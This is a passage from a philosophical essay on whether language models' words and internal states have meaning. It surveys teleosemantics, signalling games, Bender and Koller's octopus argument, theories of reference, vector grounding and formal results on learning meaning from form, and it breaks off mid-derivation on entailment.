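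Dretske first proposed that a mental state gets its content during a learning period. While an adult corrects the child, the state fires only at horses, so a later firing at something else can be a mistake. Fodor objected that if a cow had passed in the dark during the lessons, the state would have fired at it too. So perhaps the child had learned to detect horses-or-cows-in-the-dark all along.

Dretske later argued that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it acquires this function when learning gives it control over behaviour *because* of what it indicates. He saw a remaining difficulty in certain marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets lead them north and down, away from surface oxygen, which is toxic to them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, they swim up and die. They might be wrong about where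 the oxygen-poor water is, or they might be right about magnetic north and merely unlucky.

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan answers by looking at whatever uses the signal. She defines a thing's function as what its ancestors did that explains why there are now more things like it. Fertilising an egg is the function of sperm, even though most sperm never do it. A signal's content is the condition that had to hold for its users to succeed in the way that explains their survival. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped only when there was danger, so a slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Likewise, the bacteria need oxygen-poor water, so their signal is about where that water is, and in this case it is wrong.

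A frog snaps at small dark things that move, including pellets that an experimenter throws. Millikan says that the frog's internal state means food, because snapping benefited frogs in the past only when it caught food. Karen Neander, who also explained content by function, thought that the state means something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system has the function of detecting such things. Both treat the frog's history as objective, so they agree that the state has a meaning without an interpreter. Their disagreement about what it means is a problem for any attempt to derive exact contents from biology.

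Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment raises a different problem for Millikan's view. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of Davidson, and the copy walks home and greets Davidson's friends. Since the copy has no history, Millikan has to say that its words and thoughts mean nothing yet. She accepted this, but many philosophers find it incredible.

These theories also explain why some errors belong to a system and others to its users. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* treats a thermometer with a wrong reading as malfunctioning rather than making a mistake, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the mistake is its own, because it has no users and is the one that goes hungry.

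For Dretske and Millikan, meaning depends on the history of a learner or a lineage, and an analyst only reports what that history has already determined. Training gives a language model a kind of history, since it strengthens internal states that help the model predict text. If training counts as learning in Dretske's sense, those states have functions that don't depend on users. But what they indicate is as unclear as it was for the bacteria. A state that training strengthened because it helps predict the word "Paris" might have the function of indicating the word or the city.

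### Information that a system needs

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert define semantic information as the part of the correlation between a system and its environment that causally contributes to the system's continued existence. They identify it by an intervention rather than by history.

Their test compares two runs.

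1. Start with the actual joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) of system states *x* and environment states *y*. Let everything run for a time τ and measure the system's viability, which they define as negative entropy:

$$V(p) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

This is high when the system stays within a few states, as a living body does.

2. Start again with the same states in the same proportions, but pair them at random, so that the starting distribution is *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*). Again let it run for τ. If *p*̃ is the distribution after scrambling, the value of the information is

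$$\Delta V = V(p_\tau) - V(\tilde{p}_\tau).$$

Suppose a squirrel remembers which of two trees holds its nuts. Its fur also carries pollen from whichever of two other trees it slept in. Each fact provides 1 bit, so the squirrel shares 2 bits of information with its surroundings. With its memory intact, it always finds the nuts and stays in one state, "alive", so the entropy is 0 and *V* = 0. With the memory scrambled, it goes to the wrong tree half the time and starves, and its remains are equally likely to end up in any of eight states. The entropy is then 2.5 bits, so *V* = −2.5 and the value of the memory is Δ*V* = 2.5.

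Scrambling the pollen changes nothing. To find the amount of semantic information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the smallest correlation that keeps viability at its actual level:

$$I_{\text{sem}} = \min \{\, I_q(X;Y) : V(q_\tau) = V(p_\tau) \,\},$$

where *q* ranges over partial scramblings of the starting distribution and *I* is mutual information, the average of the PMI scores that linguists use for words. The squirrel has 1 bit of semantic information out of its 2. A rock also carries traces of its surroundings, but scrambling them barely affects how long it lasts, so the value of its information is very low. The same goes for a hurricane.

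This definition doesn't need an interpreter to assign meaning, but an analyst has to choose the boundary of the system, the time τ and the measure of viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that viability can be defined in several ways, and entropy is not clearly the best choice, since a frozen squirrel, like a living one, stays in a narrow range of states. A more serious problem is that people mean many things that have no bearing on their survival. Someone who knows how many moons Mars has would live just as long if that knowledge were scrambled. The definition captures which information affects a system's viability, which is narrower than what its states are about.

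The measure also gives an odd result for a trained model. A file of numbers on a disk will last as long whether or not the numbers match the world, so by this measure it resembles a rock. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that much of their approach applies to any dynamical system. An analyst could instead count a model as surviving only while its developers keep it in service, and they would soon stop using it if what it had learned were scrambled. The result therefore depends on what the analyst counts as the system.

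### Signals that acquire a meaning

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis described a simple signalling game between rational players. He explained conventional meaning by what speakers believe and expect of each other, which left the meaning of those beliefs unexplained. Brian Skyrms showed in *Signals* (2010) that players can learn such a game without any beliefs.

In a hypothetical example, one monkey sees whether an eagle or a leopard is coming, each equally likely, and makes call A or call B. A second monkey hears only the call, and either hides in a bush or climbs a tree. Hiding works against eagles, and climbing works against leopards. Both monkeys do well if the act fits the predator, and neither does if it doesn't. Their learning can be modeled as drawing balls from urns.

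1. The caller has one urn for "eagle" and one for "leopard", each with one A ball and one B ball. The listener has an urn for each call, with one "hide" ball and one "climb" ball.
2. In each round, the caller draws a ball from the urn for the predator it sees and makes that call. The listener draws from the urn for that call and acts. Both put their balls back.
3. If the act fits the predator, each adds another ball of the kind it has just drawn to the same urn.

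At first the monkeys succeed half the time, and the calls carry no information. Suppose that in the first round an eagle comes, the caller draws A and the listener hides. The "eagle" urn now has two A balls to one B, and the A urn has two "hide" balls to one "climb". The chance of success in the next round is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{37}{72} \approx 0.514,$$

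and a call now carries about 0.02 bits about the predator. The lucky round has made its own repetition slightly more likely. To see where this leads, suppose that after many rounds a fraction *q* of the balls in every urn fit the same code (A with eagles and hiding, B with leopards and climbing). The monkeys then succeed with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

| *q* | Success | Information in a call (bits) |
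|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.67 | 56% | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

Raffaele Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that in this game, when eagles and leopards are equally likely, the learning process approaches a perfect code with probability 1. Chance decides whether A ends up paired with eagles or leopards, so the code is as arbitrary as any human convention. A perfect code is less certain in other games. If nearly all the predators are leopards, the listener may learn to climb no matter which call it hears, and the calls may never carry any information.

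Even a perfect code leaves open whether A means "there is an eagle" or "hide!", because the eagle and the hiding always occur together. The probabilities alone also don't make any call a mistake. If the caller makes call A at a leopard once in a hundred times, that just makes A slightly less informative. To say that this call was false, we need something like Millikan's account, in which A is about eagles because its success with eagles kept it in use.

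The game has two learners but no interpreter, because the listener responds to the call without assigning it a meaning. Searle could object that "signal" and "success" are the theorist's words, but how often the monkeys escape doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. If an engineer trained two neural networks to play this game, their signals would carry 1 bit of information about the situation whether or not she looked at them.

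A model trained only on a log of the calls could not learn which call went with which predator, or that there were any predators. Since eagles and leopards are equally common, the log of a perfect code would look like a series of coin tosses, and swapping every A with every B would leave its statistics unchanged. Ordinary text has far more structure than this log, because people combine words to describe how the things they talk about are related.

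## Whether text alone can give a language model meaning

Ordinary text has far more structure than a log of monkey calls, and a language model can find much of it. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that a model could not learn what words mean from any amount of this structure. Many later arguments about meaning in language models respond to theirs or try to improve on it.

### The octopus on the cable

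Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents people use them to communicate. These intents are about things outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" has an actual window in mind.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

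At first A notices nothing, because small talk only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it can't build the catapult. But B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that and A is satisfied. Bender and Koller say that the reply makes sense only because A makes sense of it. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and O can't give a useful answer.

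When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. Sahlgren and Carlsson thought O could do the same if it also tapped the transatlantic internet cable and read twenty years of web traffic. Bender and Koller had already argued that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people keep forming new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But only a learner that memorises has this problem. Someone who has learned to add can work out new sums without having memorised them.

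So the bear is not what makes the argument work. O still couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of objects, and Sahlgren and Carlsson accept that. To get from there to the claim that form alone cannot teach meaning, Bender and Koller need three premises:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. A learner can't work out a relation from data that contain only one side of it.

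The argument depends mainly on premise 3, though critics often attack premise 1. Premise 3 is false as a general rule. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated Neptune's position from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, before anyone had identified Neptune as a planet. He could do this because he knew the law of gravity and few explanations fitted the irregularities. The argument therefore needs a more specific claim, that text is consistent with too many different relations between words and things. Newman's objection to Russell supports this claim, and mathematicians have since proved theorems about when it holds.

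Bender and Koller support premise 3 with an example from programming. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what the programs do when run, and then asking it to run one. They call this test ridiculous and say that this is their point, because the training data lack what the model would need. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks such as `assert double(4) == 8`. Bender and Koller concede that a model might learn the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

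That condition seems unnecessary. A model that predicts the next token will predict the 8 more reliably if it can infer what `double` does, even if nobody has specified what a test is. Ordinary prose contains similar records, such as "She asked him for the salt, and he passed it to her", which describes a request and the action that satisfied it.

They also discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They write that if these programs became as accurate as those that learn from translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. If they can say this about any task a model performs well, it is hard to see what performance would count as evidence against their conclusion.

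Their more concrete evidence is that Dutch children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and that toddlers pick up a name when the speaker is paying attention to the same object as they are. This is good evidence about how children learn, but a language model reads far more text than any child hears, so it may not need the same help.

### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave this criticism its best-known name in a paper about the environmental harm, biases and other risks of large language models. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together sequences of words according to probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". People now often use "stochastic parrot" to say that a model merely repeats its training text.

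Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, regard this as a misunderstanding. They say the parrot metaphor is a warning against inferring understanding from fluent language, because training on text lacks the social and physical setting in which people use words. They don't take it to deny that a model has abilities or has learned some internal structure. This is reasonable, but the original paper encouraged the misunderstanding by saying that models stitch language together haphazardly. Piantadosi and Hill object to the comparison because they think a language model has rich internal states that cause its output, while a parrot repeating phrases does not. Their objection is stronger against the popular reading of the phrase than against the one Freire and colleagues defend.

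### Text as coloured dots

In *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)* (2023), William Benzon writes that texts contain no meaning, because meaning exists only in readers' heads. He asks us to imagine replacing every word in a model's training text with a coloured dot, always using the same colour for the same word. A model trained on these strings would be just like an ordinary language model, except that its users would have to prompt it with dots. Nobody would see any meaning in its output, but an English speaker could read it if we put the words back.

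Recoding text as coloured dots shows that a model doesn't depend on what words look like. English doesn't either, since people would read dots as easily as print if everyone had learned the colours at school. The recoding also preserves all the information in the text, because anyone with the key can reverse it. One commenter on the post pointed out that "the man rode the horse" is more likely than "the horse rode the man" because people ride horses, and that the corresponding dots would show the same pattern.

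Benzon's full view is more careful than his slogan. He divides a word's meaning into what a speaker intends by it, its relations to other words, and its "adhesion", which links a concept to the world. For example, people identify salt mainly by its taste, but NaCl by a chemical theory. The two words even apply to different things, since kitchen salt contains impurities. He thinks language models have the relations without the adhesion, and he finds it remarkable how well they do with relations alone.

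Another commenter objected that their knowledge of the Higgs boson, a particle detected at CERN, came entirely from what other people had said and written. What the commenter says about the particle still depends on the world, because they would say something else if the experiments had turned out differently. The same is true of a model trained on reports of those experiments. Benzon had already told other commenters that people have a life before language, and that without the words they connect directly to the physical world, the whole structure of language would be cut off from it.

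Before reading about the Higgs boson in a physics article, the commenter had presumably used words like "heavy" and "collide" for things they had felt and seen. They could build on those words, much as someone in Harnad's example can learn "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". The Higgs boson example shows that text can extend a reader's existing connection to the world, but not that text can provide the first one.

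The same commenter imagined giving all of English writing, without pictures, to people on another planet who have a civilisation like ours but know nothing about Earth. The commenter expected them to work out most of English. They could plausibly start with the numerals, because page numbers run in order, then move to mathematics and then physics. But, like Ventris with Linear B, they would have a language and a world of their own to guess from, and a model at the start of training has neither.

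### What meaning does to form

Sahlgren and Carlsson argue that a learner needs only text to learn meaning if differences in meaning affect the text. People tend to say different things when they mean different things, and a model can be trained on those differences. If a meaning had no effect on what people said, listeners couldn't pick it up either, and communication would be impossible.

They are right that a model can learn the effects, but different causes can have the same effects. Bender and Koller accept that a model learns "some reflection of meaning" from text, so the two sides disagree less about what models learn than about whether it counts as part of meaning.

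Piantadosi and Hill say that it does, because they think a concept gets its meaning mainly from its role among other concepts. They compare words to the symbols in the physical law

$$f = m \cdot a.$$

The equation F = ma states how force, mass and acceleration are related without defining any of them. Most people who use it can't say what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about mass still have meaning. Similarly, the octopus lacks the part of the meaning of "coconut" that concerns what coconuts look like, but it can have other parts, which an analyst would have to look for in its internal states.

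Hattiangadi and Schoubye test this idea on "and", which should suit the idea because the word doesn't refer to anything. On a common account, to mean *and* by a word is to use it according to two rules: from A and B, infer "A and B"; from "A and B", infer A and infer B. They grant for the sake of argument that models follow these rules. But an electronic AND gate has the same pattern, since its output voltage is high exactly when both inputs are high. They conclude that the pattern amounts to *and* only if A and B are already claims that can be true or false, and they deny that a model's sentences are.

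Their point is stronger than their example suggests. A gate that computes "and" when high voltage stands for "true" computes "or" when high voltage stands for "false", because its output is then false exactly when both inputs are false. So the gate alone doesn't determine whether it expresses "and" or "or".

This kind of swap is harder to make in a language. Someone who writes "the shop is open and it is raining" may well go on to mention an umbrella, but someone who writes "or" instead of "and" has not said that it is raining. Conceptual role is supposed to depend on the whole network of such connections, so an isolated gate is a poor test of it. But a larger network may still fit more than one interpretation, as with "water" in the Twin Earth thought experiment.

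Freire and colleagues have a different doubt, about whether the theory applies to language models. They say that a model's internal processes don't resemble the inferences the theory describes, and that those inferences rely on prior, non-linguistic representations of the world. The comparison with people does depend on whether the processes resemble those inferences. But Piantadosi and Hill could reply that a model might develop such representations during training.

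### Whether a model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether the words a language model produces refer to anything. They separate this from Bender and Koller's question of whether a model can learn what words refer to. A model's words might refer to something even if the model has not learned what they refer to.

In an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, ants leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Luke knows of Peano only from one mistaken sentence he read, so the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Even so, when Luke writes "Peano",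 he refers to Peano. Following Saul Kripke and Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the name's history, because Luke got it from people whose use of it leads back to Peano.

Suppose a language model trains on the sentence Luke read and then produces the one he texted. They argue that its input was "forms with particular histories of referential use", not bare form. Like Luke, the model has no access to that history. Whether its word refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses "Peano" for Peano. They don't claim to have settled whether it does, but they think a model that takes part in ordinary conversations looks more like Luke than like the ants. If membership also requires drawing the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", they see no special difficulty, since models learn connections between words.

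This argument supports the learning view less than it seems to. If one false sentence is enough for a model to refer to Peano, the model needs hardly any knowledge of him to do so, and the reference comes from the people who used his name. But the argument counts against the idea that readers supply the meaning of a model's output, since the output would be connected to Peano before anyone read it.

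Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Kripke himself required an intention. Someone who learns the name "Napoleon" from another speaker must intend to use it for the same man that speaker does. If they use it to name their pet aardvark instead, they are no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen say that any such intention must be "lightweight", a general intention to be part of a community, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention isn't enough, because a speaker also needs particular intentions to settle what ambiguous words mean.

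Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose an account of reference that doesn't require intentions, in which a name can refer to whatever is the main causal source of the information a system has stored under it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of what a model has stored under that name, then a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a serious problem if the model stores all its information under a name together, but less so if it uses the surrounding text to distinguish people who share a name, as its later layers can distinguish the two uses of "bat".

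Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy, who approach meaning as internalists, replied to Mandelkern and Linzen in 2024. They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, but warn against extending it to words in general. Names suit the argument unusually well because the history of a name like "Peano" leads back to one man, whereas the history of a word like "tea" leads to many different liquids and to what people wanted from them.

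### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have these attitudes.

It follows that what a language model produces has no literal meaning. In their main case for premise 1, Sita mistakes a baseball bat for the animal, and her word "bat" means the animal even though nobody else would understand it that way. Another of their examples is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them, so the second sentence has at least four readings. Most people would probably assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, it is easy to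 read the sentence as about Sita. They say that only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct. A model has no such intention when it produces these sentences, so it hasn't said anything.

The problem also arises with words that aren't ambiguous. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130 cm five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age, but false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all expressions, because the same marks could have different meanings in infinitely many possible languages.

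One could reply that the conversation often settles the meaning. If a user has just explained that Sita is short-sighted and asks how she recognised Maya, the glasses in the answer are fairly clearly Sita's. The bat case shows that a speaker's intention can override the most natural interpretation, but context may still settle the meaning when there is no such intention.

Premise 2 is harder to assess. Hattiangadi and Schoubye count a thought that leads someone to speak as an implicit intention, so the premise has to mean that nothing inside a language model plays this role. They give four main reasons.

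- Tokenisers cut text into fragments according to how common they are, which loses information about which units have a meaning.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so a model has no way of knowing that its numbers encode language.
- Training teaches a model only to predict tokens, so if it has any beliefs, they are about tokens.
- Asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, Sita remembers facts about the subway. A model calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text and picks one partly at random.

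None of these reasons is decisive. Nerve signals carry no label showing whether they come from an eye or an ear, but people see and hear. Natural selection favours only reproduction, yet it has produced animals with beliefs about food. Engineers can switch off the random choice without changing the rest of the model. A model does calculate probabilities, but that doesn't rule out that it has stored facts about the subway, just as a description of Sita's nerve cells wouldn't rule out that she remembers them.

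Piantadosi and Hill think models do have intentions in a thin sense, because internal states with conceptual roles cause their words. They also think large models probably plan implicitly what they write. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit intentions, this disagreement is partly factual, and researchers can investigate it by examining particular models.

The imaginary community's texts match English sign for sign, so the two sets of texts would produce identical models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that a model isn't sensitive to what words mean. But Oscar and his double on Twin Earth are also the same inside, and their words still refer to different liquids. So the sameness of the two models doesn't show that their words mean nothing. To distinguish the models from Oscar, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to say that he has intentions and the models don't, which repeats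 premise 2.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use this imaginary community against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare a model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the copier intends nothing by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, but only because the copier preserves the meaning Carson gave her text. They deny that a model does this, because it responds to statistical patterns and not to whether anyone could understand the text. But a photocopier doesn't respond to that either. The more important difference is that a model writes new sentences, so there may be no original whose meaning those sentences preserve.

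Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people can learn so much from a model's sentences even if those sentences are meaningless. In their example, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The user takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker wrote it, and she ends up with a true belief. The meaning she assigns is "ersatz" but useful. On their account, she hasn't learned this from testimony, because nobody has told her anything.

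This explains how a reader can learn something from one answer, but not why the pretence keeps working. If an ant's trail happened to answer a question, it would be a fluke, and nobody would rely on the next trail. People do rely on language models, because reading the output as English gives true answers to many questions, and assigning it other meanings would not. This is probably because people who knew about bats wrote the training text, and the model retained some of what they knew. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this and still say that the output has no meaning of its own, but the reader is much less free to choose an interpretation of it than of the ant's trail.

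### Human feedback and images

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the lists of numbers inside a model could be about things in the world without anyone interpreting them. They separate five things that researchers call grounding:

- referential grounding, which connects internal states to the things they represent;
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects words to perception and movement;
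- relational grounding, which connects words to other words;
- communicative grounding, which is the common ground that people establish in a conversation;
- epistemic grounding, which connects words to a store of facts.

They argue that only the referential kind answers their question, so a model could in principle have what it needs without a body or a camera.

Coelho Mollo and Millière build on theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, which explain what a state represents by its function. Training on text gives many states the function of predicting words. But developers usually train chatbots further using human feedback. People compare several answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the raters prefer true answers, training strengthens internal states that help the model get facts right, which gives these states a function that involves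 the world. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some models may achieve referential grounding in limited domains even without such feedback. They don't claim that any of these models understand language or know what they mean.

Raters reward answers that *seem* true to them, so a state that human feedback strengthened might have the function of indicating what raters will approve of rather than what is true, just as a frog's state might be about small dark moving things and not about food. Developers have since made more use of tasks that a computer can check. If a model is rewarded only when the program it writes works, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. This training gives the model the information about what its code does that Bender and Koller said was missing from their Java example, but it doesn't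 give the model comparable information about words like "lemon".

Jumbly Grindrod also uses Millikan's theory, but he applies it to the words that a model produces. For Millikan, words have their own functions, which they acquired because using them in certain ways helped speakers and listeners. Freire and colleagues describe Grindrod as arguing that a model's words are about the world because the model produces them by using a correspondence between its internal states and the world. They object that this wouldn't justify attributing a mind to the model. Grindrod can agree, since he argues that words can be meaningful even if whatever produces them has no mental states of the right kind.

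Images change the octopus argument more directly. Some models trained on captioned pictures produce similar lists of numbers for a photograph of a coconut and the word "coconut". An octopus with this training could pick out the coconut. Bender and Koller never denied this, and they say a system might learn meaning from richer data to the extent that the data reflect what people intend. Benzon also limits his claim to models trained on text alone.

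Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A computer also stores a picture as a list of numbers, so a model might learn which pictures go with which words without either being about anything. Searle said much the same about attaching a camera to his Chinese room. But a photograph of a coconut is caused by a real coconut, while the word "coconut" in a story need not be. The remaining question is whether training gives the model's states the function of tracking coconuts or only of matching pictures with captions.

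*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* cites studies in which vision-language models underuse the picture and describe things that aren't in it, and treats this as a reason to think their intentionality is still only derived. These failures show that the models use images poorly, but they don't show that images can't connect words to things, since a person can describe a photograph carelessly and still know what a coconut looks like.

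Many leading models now learn from images as well as text, so the original octopus argument no longer covers them, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument still might. A camera could show a model whether the thing stuck in the window is an animal or a baseball bat, but Sita's mistake suggests that identifying the object is different from knowing what a speaker means by "bat".

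## What has been proved about learning meaning from text

Bender and Koller's octopus argument depends on the claim that text fits too many meanings for a learner to find the right ones. Nobody can prove or refute this claim without defining exactly what counts as a meaning and how people choose what to write. Researchers have tried several definitions since 2021. A learner can recover meaning from form alone under some of them, but not under others, however much text it reads.

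### Learning which expressions have the same value

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, start from Bender and Koller's example of a learner that sees only program code. They let this learner ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any piece of surrounding code, and it always gets a true answer, which is more help than unit tests would give. Ordinary text only occasionally contains such answers, so whatever this learner can't do should also be impossible for one that only reads.

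The learner, μ, turns each expression *e* into a representation μ(*e*). A second program, δ, receives two of these representations and a context κ, which is the text to the left and right of the expression. It has to decide whether the two expressions have the same value in that context, and it can't ask any questions of its own. The learner "emulates" the language if δ is always right:

$$\text{value}(e, \kappa) = \text{value}(e', \kappa) \iff \delta(\mu(e), \mu(e'), \kappa) = 1.$$

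Whether this is possible depends on a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. A language of sums is strongly transparent, because "2+2" is 4 inside any longer sum. Python is not, because *x* can be 2 in one program and 5 in another. English is not either, because "she" can refer to different people in different sentences.

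For a strongly transparent language, a simple procedure works.

1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first.
2. To represent an expression, go down the list and ask whether each string has the same value as the expression.
3. Stop at the first "yes" and use that string's position in the list as the representation.

The search stops at "4" for both "2+2" and "3+1", so they get the same number. It stops at "5" for "2+3". The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself.

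This procedure doesn't reveal what any of the values are. If "4" stood for a cherry and "5" for a cat, the learner would get the same answers, as with Putnam's permutations. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is the relation between words and objects in the world, a system without access to the world can't understand it in any direct sense. They ask only whether such a system can determine if two expressions have the same meaning.

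If values depend on context, even that can become impossible. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small Python-like languages, each with its own secret number *M*, which may be infinite. Every program contains a number *n*, and the expression `leq()` is true in that program if *n* is less than *M*. The learner must represent `leq()` and `True` well enough for δ to determine, for every *n*, whether they have the same value.

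1. Suppose *M* is infinite. Then `leq()` is always true, and the learner hears "yes" each time it asks whether `leq()` equals `True`.
2. The learner has to stop asking at some point. Suppose the largest *n* it has asked about is 1,000.
3. If *M* had been 1,001, it would have heard the same answers and built the same representations.
4. But when *n* is 2,000, `leq()` is true if *M* is infinite and false if *M* is 1,001. Because δ receives the same representations in both cases, it must be wrong in one of them.

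So no program can emulate every language in this family. The difficulty comes from not knowing *M*, since each language on its own is easy to compute. If *n* never went above 1,000, the learner could settle every case with about ten questions by repeatedly halving the range.

The standard is also very strict, because a learner that was right about every number up to a trillion and wrong after that would still fail. A person who could ask the same questions would fail too. Lewis answered Hawthorne's similar objection about very long sentences by preferring simple rules, and a learner with the same preference could be right nearly all the time. Merrill and colleagues leave error-tolerant emulation to future work. They write that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than their examples because what a word like "that" refers to can depend on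 things outside the text.

### A test on artificial and natural language

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary training achieves what the theorem allows. They generated logical formulas from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". They then trained models from scratch on about 819 million equations between formulas with the same value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). T and F never appeared alone on either side of an equation, so no equation directly stated a formula's value. One model predicted the next token, as GPT-2 does, and another filled in gaps, as RoBERTa does.

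They then changed the language so that "not T" also turned every T in the neighbouring phrase into F. The formulas looked the same as before, but the value of T now depended on context.

Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the models' internal states whether two new formulas had the same value. They also tested directly whether the models gave a higher probability to the correct value of a formula. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

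| Model and test | Fixed values | Values that depend on context |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token model, probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| Next-token model, direct test | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gap-filling model, probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Gap-filling model, direct test | 95.4% | 50.4% |

The next-token model did worse when values depended on context but stayed well above chance. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't imply that every such language is unlearnable. The models also had to learn what "=" means. When the training data contained each equation in only one direction, the probe on the next-token model scored 50.5%. Adding equations of the form *a* = *a* raised this to 92.7%, and adding the reverse of each equation as well raised it to 98.8%.

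In natural language, "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, although both names refer to the same man. Wu and colleagues prove that a language with such sentences can't be strongly transparent if the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts.

They then tested whether GPT-2-XL and BERT-large represent this. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" can differ in truth, because she may not know that he was first, whereas "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" must be both true or both false. A probe distinguished the two kinds of pair perfectly, but it could do so just by detecting verbs like "wants". When every sentence contained a verb of each kind, the probe scored 50.4% on GPT-2-XL and 51.0% on BERT-large.

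These models date from 2018 and 2019, so the result is dated. It was also weak evidence that the models lacked the distinction, because the probe on the gap-filling model also scored 50% on formulas that the model itself evaluated correctly 95% of the time. Current chatbots readily explain the Superman example, though their training data probably includes many explanations of it.

### Entailment from cooperative speakers

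Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, rely on assumptions about the people who write the text instead of on the true answers. Like Lewis, they take the meaning of a sentence to be the set of possible worlds where it is true, so *x* entails *y* if *y* is true in every world where *x* is true.

The proof begins with speakers who pick at random from the sentences they believe. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two cats, each equally likely, and the speaker knows which. She can say "John has no cats", "John has a cat" (true if he has one or two) or "John has two cats", or she can stop. She has three options if John has two cats and two options otherwise.

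A text starts "John has two cats. John has a cat." with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. It starts by saying "John has two cats" twice with the same probability. In the other direction the probabilities differ. "John has a cat. John has two cats." also has a probability of 1/27, but saying "John has a cat" twice has a probability of 13/108, because it can also happen when John has only one cat. For speakers like this,

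$$x \text{ entails } y \iff p(xy) = p(xx).$$

Real people don't say things just because they are true. Grice proposed in 1975 that cooperative speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill and colleagues turn this into a formula for the probability that a speaker in world *w* produces a text *z*:

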